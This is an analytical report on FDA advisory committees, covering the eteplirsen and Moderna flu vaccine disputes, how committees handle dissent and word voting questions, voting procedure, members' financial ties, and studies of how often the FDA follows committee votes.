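The reviewers of eteplirsen largely agreed with one another, and the disagreement came from more senior levels of the agency. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who cannot make dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Eteplirsen is meant to help them produce a shortened version of it. Sarepta's main evidence came from 12 boys, whom it compared with untreated boys from outside the trial.

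The FDA reviewers' briefing document for the meeting of 25 April 2016 was negative. After more than three years of treatment, the boys' dystrophin averaged about 0.9 percent of the normal level. The reviewers also doubted Sarepta's comparison of how far treated and untreated boys could walk in six minutes, because the distance depends partly on effort and encouragement, and everyone in the trial knew who was receiving the drug.

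Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, reminded members at the meeting that rejecting a drug that works can also do great harm when the disease is devastating. Dozens of patients, relatives and doctors spoke in favour of approval. The committee voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown an increase in dystrophin large enough for accelerated approval. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the trial results did not show that the drug worked.

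Woodcock decided in favour of accelerated approval that summer. By then she also had results from another trial, in which average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal over 48 weeks. She thought even a small increase could matter in this disease. Ellis Unger, who headed the office above the neurology division, appealed through the dispute procedure. The chair of the review board agreed with him that the evidence was weak, but Robert Califf, then the Commissioner, let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA approved the drug on 19 September 2016 and published the memos from both sides.

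Unlike the aducanumab committee, the eteplirsen committee voted on the early measure behind the approval, and it split almost evenly. Its members had the reviewers' case in writing but heard only a general argument from Woodcock, who would have more say in the decision. They could not examine her reasons for thinking that so little dystrophin might help, nor could they see the later measurement. The briefing package should have included her case in writing. Since one member voting the other way would have reversed the result, reading her case might have changed the committee's advice, though a closer look at her reasons could equally have reduced support for the drug.

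### Moderna's flu vaccine: refusal, then a unanimous vote

The disagreement over Moderna's vaccine began before any committee was involved. Moderna's main trial compared the vaccine with a standard-dose flu vaccine, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends other kinds, including a high-dose one, for people aged 65 and over. In August 2025, FDA staff asked Moderna to justify the relevance of the results to this age group.

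Moderna took the unusual step of publishing the refusal letter from Vinay Prasad, then the vaccine centre's director. Prasad wrote on 3 February that the control group did not reflect "the best-available standard of care" and that the application was therefore inadequate for review (MedCity News, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding noted that the director of the review office, not the centre's director, customarily signs such letters. Moderna replied that the FDA's guidance did not require such a control group and that the agency had earlier signed off on the trial plans, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock* (2026).

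The accounts of what staff thought come mainly from the news site STAT. It reported that Prasad had overruled career scientists who were preparing to review the application, according to *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application for new mRNA flu* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad Weathers Personal Controversy, Internal Strife Amid Moderna Imbroglio* added that staff had argued against a refusal at a January meeting, and that David Kaslow, the head of the vaccines office, had written a memo opposing it. An HHS spokesperson disputed that Prasad had overruled the scientists, but acknowledged disagreement by describing a "diverse set of conclusions" among staff. Claims about how many staff opposed Prasad and what Kaslow wrote come from press reports.

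On 17 February, Moderna proposed instead to seek traditional approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over. For the older group, it would rely mainly on a second trial, in which 3,003 people received either its vaccine or a high-dose one. The FDA accepted the application for review the same day but still listed the original control group as a possible problem.

In the June briefing document, staff reported "no major deficiencies" in the evidence that the vaccine worked. Among the 40,805 participants in the main trial, 411 people who received Moderna's vaccine caught flu with symptoms, compared with 557 who received the standard vaccine, a relative reduction of 26.6 percent. The staff nevertheless raised four issues for the committee:

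- The main trial had not compared the vaccine with one that the CDC prefers for people 65 and over.
- Only 60 participants caught the one influenza B strain in the vaccine, too few to be confident that it protects better against that strain.
- The results covered one flu season and left out people with weak immune systems and the very frail.
- For older people, the case for approval depended on antibody levels, which might not predict protection.

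Reporters disagreed about how critical this was. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, described the reviewers as sceptical about the benefits, while Fierce Biotech (2026) thought the documents boded well for Moderna. Both readings are defensible, but the second better predicted the outcome. The committee voted unanimously for the vaccine on 18 June (BioPharm International, *FDA Advisory Panel Votes 9-0 in Favor of Moderna's mRNA Flu Vaccine*, 2026), and the FDA approved it on 5 August by both of the routes Moderna had proposed.

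Nobody defended the refusal to the committee. The FDA's agenda, *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026), allotted Kaslow five minutes to introduce the meeting and assigned the agency's main presentation to two clinical reviewers. The briefing document's executive summary stated when the FDA received and filed the application but did not mention the refusal in between. Prasad had left the agency at the end of April, and Commissioner Marty Makary left soon afterwards. Both were forced to resign, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026).

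But members did see the substance of Prasad's objection. The staff wrote that the control group in a trial of older people should receive the relevant standard of care, and they listed this issue first. So the staff and Prasad seem to have agreed about the trial's main weakness but disagreed about whether it justified refusing to review the application.

The vote does not settle that disagreement. The application had changed since February, and *Biologics License Application for STN 125869/0* (Kulinski, 2026) lists two voting questions, which covered only whether benefits outweighed risks in each age group. The FDA also gave Prasad's objection some weight in the end. It granted only accelerated approval for people 65 and over, and Moderna has to run a further trial against a vaccine that the CDC prefers for that age group. The refusal still looks excessive, because the reviewers were able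 to deal with the problem during an ordinary review.

The case also shows how much a single agency position can depend on who is in charge. Bloomberg Government's *Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Wins FDA Advisory Committee Backing* (2026) described the vote as part of a wider retreat from decisions made under the previous leadership. The main trial was the same in February and June, but a committee that met under Prasad might well have received a much more critical briefing document about it.

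### What a committee can do with each kind of dissent

An organiser can put a dissenting view in an appendix, circulate it as a separate memo, give the dissenter time to speak, or leave it out.

| Treatment of the dissent | What members can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| In an appendix | Look up the contrary analysis | Noticing it, and seeing how much it matters |
| In a separate, signed memo | Follow the whole argument in the dissenter's words | Testing it, if the author does not speak |
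| In its own presentation | Question the dissenter and hear colleagues reply | Judging a technical dispute in a short time |
| Left out | Look for weaknesses themselves | Knowing that anyone at the agency disagreed |

An appendix is probably the weakest way to disclose reviewers' disagreement, because so many members read little beyond the executive summary. A memo is much better if the summary mentions it. The aducanumab committee made good use of such a memo, though with a biostatistician's help.

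Members can learn the most when the dissenting reviewer presents, as the rosiglitazone meetings showed. They can ask him what evidence would change his mind and ask his colleagues why they were not persuaded. But a good speaker may sway members with a weak analysis, so they also need the memo beforehand. When Woodcock spoke about eteplirsen, members heard an influential view but had no written analysis to check.

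### One position or several

A single agency position has advantages. Committee members who spend only a few hours on the documents cannot judge every argument among a dozen specialists, and most of those arguments would not affect the vote. Reviewers may also speak more freely in internal meetings if they do not expect every tentative doubt to reach investors. The agency has to make one decision, so it is reasonable to ask its managers to explain their position. If the FDA presented five opinions, a sponsor could quote only the most favorable one.

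Committee members give the FDA's document a lot of weight, and the device panellists rated it well above the sponsor's. If the document looks unanimous when it is not, members will be more confident than the evidence warrants and will have no reason to probe the point on which the reviewers split. Publishing dissent helps prevent this, and it also makes it harder for a director to overrule staff quietly. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former committee members, one of whom wanted such disagreements to be "a matter of public scrutiny". Another asked leaders who went ahead despite opposition to explain which data they had used.

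The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of disagreement. Managers can reasonably settle a dispute about the wording of a warning or the best way to draw a chart, but they should leave it to the committee if a member who accepted the dissenting view would vote differently. Graham's case against rosiglitazone, the statistician's case against aducanumab and Woodcock's case for eteplirsen all meet that test. Few applications are likely to produce more than one or two such disputes, so publishing them would not give members too much to read.

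In those few disputes, the dissenter could write two or three signed pages, the majority would reply, and both could answer questions at the meeting. Deciding which disputes qualify is harder, because the managers who would normally choose are often parties to them. An official outside the review division's chain of command could choose instead. The FDA already has an appeals board outside its centres, though in the eteplirsen case the appeal came only after the committee had voted.

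## Putting the question and taking the vote

The FDA writes the question that the committee votes on, and the wording limits what the vote can mean. Even if the committee has read both briefing documents and every dissenting memo, a badly worded question can waste much of the work that went into the documents.

### Who writes the question, and when the sponsor sees it

The FDA's voting questions usually ask whether a product works, whether it is safe, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency's guidance for committee members and staff, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), gives the sponsor no part in drafting these questions. The sponsor learns the focus of the meeting about eleven weeks ahead, but it may not see the questions until it receives the agency's briefing document, which should include them "to the extent possible". By then the sponsor has submitted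 its own briefing document, so it may have written its case without knowing exactly what members will vote on.

The FDA can also change a question late, as it did for camizestrant. A sponsor could fairly ask for the wording at the start, but the FDA could reply that its reviewers do not yet know the main issue. Sharing a draft question at the eleven-week stage, and publishing a reason for any later change, would largely address both concerns.

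The chair can add a voting question after checking with the designated federal officer or another senior official that it fits the announced topic and does not compromise the conflict-of-interest screening. This gives the committee some freedom, but only if someone thinks of a question to add.

### What a yes vote means

Questions that sound alike can produce different answers from the same person.

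| Question | What a yes vote means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence show that the drug works? | The effect is real | Whether it is large enough to matter |
| Is the benefit meaningful? | The effect matters to patients | Whether the harms are acceptable |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Patients would gain on balance | How large the gain is, and how sure the member is of it |
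| Should the FDA approve the drug? | The member would allow it on the market | Which consideration persuaded the member |

A drug might have a small, well-proven effect and almost no side effects. A member could vote that its benefit is not meaningful but still outweighs its risks. For a drug that prolongs life but often damages the heart, the same member might vote that the benefit is meaningful but does not outweigh the risks. A newspaper could report any of these votes as the panel backing or rejecting the drug.

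The question about approval matches the decision the FDA has to make, but it may lead members to apply a legal standard that few of them know well and to consider matters the agency might prefer to judge itself. The answer to a narrower question is easier to interpret, though members can still bring in other reasons, as one did when voting on Moderna's flu vaccine.

The guidance, which is not binding, recommends questions with few qualifiers, no leading language and no double or triple negatives. In its first question on aducanumab, the FDA told members to leave the unsuccessful trial aside, which is hard to reconcile with this advice.

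### How often members struggle with yes or no

Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, tested the common complaint that these votes force experts into answers they do not really hold. They read the transcripts of 71 voting sessions of the cancer committee between January 2008 and October 2022. Members had explained 990 of their 1,021 votes. Two researchers checked each explanation for signs of reluctance or inner conflict, such as one member's remark that "It was 51-49 in my head," and found them in 92, or 9.3 percent.

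How often members reported difficulty with a vote seemed to depend on the wording of the question. They did so in an estimated 4 percent of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug, but in about 9 percent of votes on whether benefits outweighed risks. The figure was about 15 percent when the FDA asked whether it should require a randomised trial, and 19 percent when it asked whether to withdraw or maintain an approved use. One member believed a drug worked and deserved approval, but hated having to answer a question about benefits and risks instead.

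But the FDA may ask different questions about different kinds of drugs, and the analysis did not adjust for how strong each application was, so some of the difficulty may have come from the evidence. The most common reason members gave, in 28 of the 92 explanations, was an unconvincing analysis that the sponsor had devised after seeing the data. Another 23 mentioned patients' need for new treatments, and only 7 mentioned the phrasing of the question.

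Greenberg and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of yes-or-no votes is not in itself a reason to abandon them. Their evidence supports this for one committee, although some members probably struggled without saying so. But a member can find a vote easy and still have reservations that the count does not show, as several members who voted for capivasertib did.

### The voting procedure

The 2008 guidance sets out a simple order of events:

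1. The chair or the designated federal officer draws out the views of all members, including those without a vote.
2. Before voting begins, the chair or an FDA official answers questions about what the question means.
3. Members vote at the same time, nowadays usually by pressing electronic buttons.
4. Nobody discusses the question until the vote is complete.
5. The names and votes go into the public record shortly afterwards, and members may explain themselves.

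If the explanations reveal that members understood the question differently, the chair or the officer can clarify it and hold another vote.

The FDA generally rules out secret ballots because it wants to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. This is sensible, since a statistician may vote no for different reasons than a heart specialist. But open voting also puts members under pressure from the people in the room. At the eteplirsen meeting, everyone who voted no had to say so in front of the patients and relatives who had asked for approval. Secret ballots would relieve that pressure, but the agency could no longer link votes to reasons, and the public could no longer check whether members with financial interests had voted differently.

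### When members could hear the earlier votes

Until August 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, usually giving their reasons. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chair called on Dr Katona first, who said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

The FDA worried that members who voted later would follow those who voted earlier. A member who leans slightly against a drug may hear five colleagues vote for it, decide that they have noticed something he missed, and vote yes as well. The FDA then counts six votes in favour, although only five people reached that view on their own.

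*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses the change from voting in turn to voting together to estimate how often members followed earlier votes. Its data cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to August 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when members voted in turn, and on 29 percent when they voted together.

Members may all agree because a question is easy, so unanimity alone does not prove that anyone followed anyone else. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member forms a private, possibly mistaken view of the evidence. Some members vote on that view alone, and others also consider the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes helped to show how members behave when they haven't heard other votes, and the exact order of the earlier, sequential votes helped to show how much hearing them changed the way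 members voted.

They estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn differed from what the member would have chosen alone. The second figure is lower because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or were too evenly split to change it. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to consider earlier votes (55 percent versus 38 percent). This may well be because people who come for a single meeting assume that the regular members know better.

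The 9 percent figure comes from simulations, so it depends on the model's assumptions. One is that every question has a correct answer, which all the members are trying to find. This assumption fits better when members are asked whether a drug works than when they are asked whether a delay in tumour growth is worth having.

A second study, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimous votes, which is that discussions became broader after the voting method changed. It covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016 and finds similar rates of unanimity, about 45 percent of questions before the change and 26 percent after it. The study measures breadth by the range of meanings among the words in each transcript. Members also shared the speaking time more equally after the change and directed more of their questions to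 one another. When the analysis controlled for breadth, the direct effect of the voting method fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The study's explanation is that members who will not hear the other votes have more reason to find out beforehand what colleagues think. The advice may also have improved, because a smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended after the change later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or received a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

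Both studies compare the years before and after 2007, but every committee changed its procedure at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Congress also tightened the rules on members' financial interests that year, which affected who could serve. An organiser still doesn't need to know how much of the improvement came from independent votes and how much from better discussion, because voting simultaneously takes almost no extra effort and probably helps with both.

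Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined one device panel's divided votes from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. If later speakers simply followed the majority, the opposite would be expected. The evidence comes from a single panel, and the result for simultaneous votes was only just statistically significant, but a chair could easily vary the speaking order.

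### Temporary members

The choice of temporary members can also affect the result. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, examined 88 drug meetings and found that half of the voters were temporary members. They compared the majority recommendation among temporary members, and among the other voters, with what the FDA did within twelve months.

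The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's action at 77 meetings and the permanent members' at 71, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction of the mismatches differed more clearly. The temporary members' recommendations favoured putting or keeping the drug on the market in 9 of their 11 mismatches, compared with 10 of 17 for the permanent members.

At 18 of the 88 meetings, only one group's recommendation matched the FDA's action. The temporary members were more favourable at 12 of these meetings and the permanent members at 6. Chance could easily produce that split. Any real difference could also have an innocent explanation, since the FDA often adds specialists who treat the disease and know how few options their patients have. Chaudhry and colleagues could not account for differences in expertise, or for people who attended several meetings.

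The figures do show how much depends on who fills the temporary seats. The FDA chooses these members for a particular product, when its reviewers may already have a view of the application. If the agency publicly stated what expertise the committee lacked and why each temporary member was suitable, it would be harder to choose people for their likely vote.

### Financial ties

Many of the people who know most about a drug have worked with the company that makes it or with a competitor. They may have received consulting fees or research grants, or own shares. The FDA can exclude committee members with these ties or grant them a waiver to take part.

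A 2005 meeting on three painkillers, including Vioxx, drew attention to committee members' financial ties to manufacturers. Members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without ties. Without the votes of members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

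*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) looked for a general pattern in the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie at 73 percent of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a suitable vote on a particular product. Excluding the people with ties would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of these meetings and more favourable at 8, but it would not have changed which side won at any of them.

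When Lurie and colleagues compared people at the same meeting, those with any tie were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug. The link was clearest for people with ties to a competitor, even though they might be expected to vote against it. They may have had a more favourable attitude to industry in general. Only 11 meetings were usable for studying ties to the sponsor, and the result was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

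*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to the sponsor as for members with no ties. For members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds were almost five times as high. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ clearly from members with none.

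If a member without any ties would have a 60 percent chance of voting for the drug, odds 1.49 times as high raise that chance to about 69 percent, and odds five times as high raise it to about 88 percent. The money may not have caused the difference, because a company may invite people who already believe in its drug onto its advisory board. Either way, a committee organiser has good reason to keep people with such ties from voting, since they arrive with a view that favours the sponsor.

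Later studies found no link between members' ties to the sponsor and their votes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 476 votes at 34 meetings from 1998 to 2018. Members with ties to the sponsor cast only 33 of those votes. Their odds of voting for approval were 1.18 times those of other members, with an uncertainty range of 0.56 to 2.39. This range includes Pham-Kanter's figure of 1.49, so the study is too small to contradict it.

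*Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (2017), by Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues including Lurie, covered members of all the FDA's committees from 2008 to 2014. It found no association between ties and votes, as Khan and colleagues report, and its much wider coverage makes it harder to dismiss. The difference from the earlier results may reflect the 2007 law, under which the FDA limited waivers to members whose expertise a committee needed. On the gastrointestinal committee, nobody with a tie to the sponsor had voted since 2006. If the rules removed the members with the closest ties, a study of those who remained could find no association even if the original concern was justified.

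Excluding members with ties can also reduce a committee's expertise. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval on the FDA's narrow measure of ties, and a link in the opposite direction on a broader measure. Votes were more strongly associated with members' characteristics, such as expertise. In a working paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, they reported that average expertise fell sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. Lurie's team was more optimistic about finding experts without ties, because 7 of the 16 committees it studied had kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20 percent.

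These results support barring people who advise only the sponsor from voting on its product. But a specialist who has worked for several competing companies may be worth keeping, provided that those ties are public.

Outsiders often cannot see financial ties when the money goes to an organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the sponsor of the product under review. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers relied on what they could find online. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but even one or two votes can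 matter when a committee is closely divided.

### The peptides meeting of July 2026

In July 2026, an FDA panel's review of four peptides involved close votes, financial interests and disagreement with the agency. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and these four had become popular with wellness influencers. Three years earlier, the FDA had stopped specialised pharmacies from making them into custom medicines for individual patients, citing safety concerns. Nobody had rigorously tested them for the uses under discussion, which included wound healing and weight loss. Narrow majorities still recommended letting the pharmacies use all four, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. He called the result a victory for the agenda of the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

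The panel thus departed from the position the FDA published in 2023. A committee that never disagreed with the agency would be of little use, and this panel's members may have had respectable reasons. The question was whether pharmacies could use an ingredient, so a member who wasn't convinced that the peptides work might still have voted yes, believing that patients and their doctors should be free to choose.

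The week before the meeting, however, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Neither these concerns nor the close results prove that anyone voted out of self-interest. But the majorities were so narrow that one or two members could have decided the outcome, so the public had a particular interest in knowing what worried the staff. An agency with such concerns should settle them before the meeting and publish its reasons for letting the members vote.

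The meeting also shows the limits of a careful briefing document. Officials who want a particular recommendation may find it easier to choose sympathetic members than to influence what the reviewers write, and simultaneous voting and neutral wording do not prevent this.

### Whether to vote at all

As FDA Commissioner, Robert Califf suggested in several interviews that votes can be useful but are not necessary at every meeting. There is a reasonable case for this view. The FDA's reviewers have studied the application for months and need to know why the experts are worried, which they cannot learn from a count of 6 to 3. Reporters and investors tend to treat the count as a verdict anyway. The agency already holds some meetings without votes, typically when it wants advice on a trial's design or a guidance document.

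Committee members want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 of them, and 87 percent gave voting the highest rating for importance. 3D Communications surveyed more than 400 current and former members, and 95 percent wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. These figures measure only members' preferences, and people who hold a vote can be expected to value it. The Federation also wants the FDA to define when committees should vote, which would at least prevent officials from dropping a vote because they expect to lose it.

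A better argument for voting is that it shows when the FDA departs from the committee's advice. When the FDA approved aducanumab, the votes made it clear that the agency had not followed its advisers. If the committee had only discussed the drug, the FDA could have truthfully reported that members differed on several points and that some saw an effect on the biology of the disease. Anyone else would have had to read a full day's transcript to learn how little support the drug had.

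This works only if the committee votes on the question that the agency later bases its decision on. The aducanumab committee never had the chance to do so. If an agency changes its grounds after a vote, it should either put the new question to the committee or state plainly that the committee has not considered it.

Some of the information lost in a yes-or-no vote is easy to recover. One cancer committee member would have preferred a scale from 1 to 10, but Greenberg and colleagues warn that such votes may be harder to interpret, and two members who both choose 6 may mean different things. The "uncertain" option on the aducanumab ballot worked better, and members used it for 13 of their 44 votes. More than half the committee was unsure about the drug's biological effect, and without this option the FDA might have reported a clear majority on that question. But members can also use the option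 to avoid a hard decision. An organiser could instead require a yes or no and ask each member to record, at the same time, how confident they are and what evidence would change their mind.

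## What the votes have been worth

The FDA usually acts in line with its advisory committees' votes. Researchers call the share of cases in which it does so concordance, and in most counts it is between 78 and 88 percent. A high figure alone doesn't show whether the committees give good advice, they repeat what the agency already thinks, or the agency is careful about which cases it sends them.

### Two studies of agreement

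In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. For each meeting, they picked one yes-or-no question and checked what the FDA did within a year. The agency acted against the majority in 22 percent of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by not approving a drug that members had endorsed.

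*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) gives the counts behind these percentages. The FDA was stricter than the committee 62 times and more lenient 21 times. It departed from the vote at about 21 percent of meetings on new products and at 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. In 12 of those 13 cases, the committee wanted action that the FDA had not taken a year later.

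Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and what public speakers said, members' conflicts of interest, or media coverage.

The second study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 82 of these, members did not vote on any regulatory action. Daval and colleagues excluded those meetings, tied votes, votes that a later vote had replaced and a few other cases, then compared the remaining 298 votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88 percent.

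For new drugs, the FDA followed positive votes more often than negative ones. It had approved 97 percent of the drugs that received a positive vote and a third of those that received a negative one. Approval took a median of 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

### Why the totals differ

The date of the count explains part of the gap between the 22 percent and 12 percent disagreement rates. In the Zhang study, 48 of the stricter decisions concerned new products that a committee had endorsed, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products. Counting those 29 as agreements would cut the disagreement rate from 22 percent to about 14 percent. The true rate is probably a little higher, because some products with negative votes may also have won approval later, and those would count as disagreements.

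Daval and colleagues counted the votes on new drugs at both dates, which makes the effect of waiting easier to see.

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Negative vote, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| FDA stricter than the committee | 22 | 5 |
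| FDA more lenient than the committee | 8 | 20 |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

The FDA looks stricter than its advisers after one year, as it does in the Zhang study, but more lenient by the later date. Overall agreement hardly changes, because late approvals add agreements after positive votes and remove them after negative ones.

Neither date is clearly right. In the one-year count, a delay over, say, a manufacturing problem is recorded as a rejection of the committee's advice. The later count has a different flaw, because an approval based on a new trial is recorded as overruling members who never saw that trial.

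Even after one year, Daval and colleagues found 86 percent agreement on new drugs, compared with about 79 percent in the Zhang study, so other differences must matter too. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, the Zhang data include some votes on medical devices, while the Daval data cover only drug committees. The periods the two studies cover overlap for only six years. On safety measures, Daval and colleagues found only 3 disagreements in 26 votes, perhaps because they gave the FDA longer to act.

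Daval and colleagues also counted a meeting as positive if members voted in favour on any one of several approval questions. A committee that accepted a drug for a few patients and rejected it for the rest would therefore count as supporting it. They could not check systematically whether the FDA approved a new drug for the same patients the committee had in mind, so the FDA and the committee may have partly disagreed in some of the cases counted as agreement.

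### Approvals after a negative vote

In 2019 the cancer committee considered selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Members voted 8 to 5 that the FDA should wait for the results of a further trial, but the agency granted accelerated approval without waiting. Vinay Prasad, then an academic, criticised the decision and put the rate of fatal side effects attributed to the drug at 8.9 percent.

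The committee also advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for a type of breast cancer. This time the agency waited, and it approved the use after seeing the results. A simple count of approvals after negative votes would treat the two cases alike, although the FDA followed the committee's advice only in the second.

The FDA rarely asks a committee to vote again when new evidence arrives. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes in twelve years, all on new drugs. For six of the drugs, the committee voted against approval the first time and in favour the second. The FDA approved all eight after the second vote. Most drugs approved after a negative vote never had a second hearing, so nobody knows whether the new evidence would have persuaded the members.

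*Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)* (Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah, 2020) covers six cancer cases in which the agency departed from the committee's vote. The FDA stressed the value of a new type of drug for patients with few options, and its own past decisions, when it was more lenient than the committee, and trial design, the choice of endpoints and the reliability of the data when it was stricter. Six cases are too few for a general rule, but a regulator will naturally give more weight to consistency with past decisions than a panel meeting for one day will.

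The most recent drugs the FDA approved after negative committee votes were Zusduri, UroGen Pharma's treatment for bladder cancer, and Blenrep, GSK's drug for multiple myeloma, both in 2025. That year it also rejected SI-6603, a back-pain treatment from the Japanese company Seikagaku, after a positive vote. BioSpace, citing the investment bank Jefferies, reported that the agency went against 3 of the year's 7 votes, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024.

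The apparent jump in 2025 rests on only seven votes. Even if the true rate of disagreement had stayed at 16 percent, there would be about a 9 percent chance of three or more disagreements in seven votes. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence that the FDA has begun to disregard its advisers, though it is a reason to watch the next few years.

### What agreement cannot show

Committee votes would sometimes match FDA decisions even if the committees knew nothing. In *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, Ma, Singh and colleagues studied 63 votes on whether to approve a new drug between 2001 and 2010. The FDA's decision matched the vote in 55 cases, or 87 percent. But the agency approved 45 of the 63 drugs, so predicting approval every time would have been right in 71 percent of cases. In the later Daval count for new drugs, always predicting approval would have been right 78 percent of the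 time, only ten percentage points below the committees.

A more basic problem is that these studies judge committee votes against the FDA's decision. If a committee and the agency both support a drug that does not work, the case counts as an agreement. If the committee rightly opposes the drug and the agency approves it anyway, the case counts against the committee.

The committee's vote is also not independent of the agency's view, because members have read the FDA's briefing document. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the FDA and a committee each reach the right answer on 80 percent of applications and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree in 68 percent of cases.

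Now suppose that at half its meetings the committee adopts the view in the FDA's document, which is also the view the FDA will act on. Agreement rises to 84 percent, the average of 100 and 68. The committee is still right only 80 percent of the time, and the FDA gets a second opinion half as often. An outsider who looked only at the agreement rate would think the arrangement had improved.

Committees do not always follow the FDA. The aducanumab committee, for example, voted against a drug that the FDA's main text favoured. But the device panellists who rated the agency's written material far above the sponsor's were presumably influenced by it, which probably explains some of the agreement in these studies.

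The FDA's choice of cases can also change the figure. Suppose that 80 of 100 applications are clear-cut and 20 are difficult, and that the agency and its advisers would agree on 95 percent of the clear-cut ones and 60 percent of the difficult ones.

| Applications sent to a committee | Expected agreements | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 76 + 12 = 88 | 88% |
| 10 clear-cut and 10 difficult | 9.5 + 6 = 15.5 | 78% |
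| Only the 20 difficult ones | 12 | 60% |

The experts and the agency are equally good in every row. An agency that consulted its advisers only on the cases where it most needed them would have the lowest concordance, and an agency could raise its concordance by sending its committees easy cases.

Ma and colleagues found that committees endorse about the same share of products as the FDA approves, and they argue from this that the agency does not screen out the clear cases. This is weak evidence, since easy and difficult applications could have the same approval rate. Their data also come from a decade in which 37 percent of new drugs went to a committee, and an agency that sends 6 percent can be much more selective. However, Daval and colleagues found that agreement stayed fairly steady while the number of meetings fell, which suggests that the mix of cases did not shift dramatically, though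 other changes could have masked a shift.

Daval and colleagues mention three possible explanations for the agreement. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may anticipate what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise meetings in a way that favours the decision it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found only one designed to estimate the votes' influence. That study, by Lavertu and Weimer (2011), found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster. But strong applications tend to win both more yes votes and approval, and it is hard to remove that effect completely.

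The FDA could learn much more about whether the meetings affect its decisions. Before each meeting, the review division could write down the decision it expected to make and how confident it was, and seal the note until after the final decision. The reviewers have almost finished their work by then, so they should be able to write the note in a few minutes. If the division changed its mind mostly after votes that went against its expectation, that would be good evidence of an effect.

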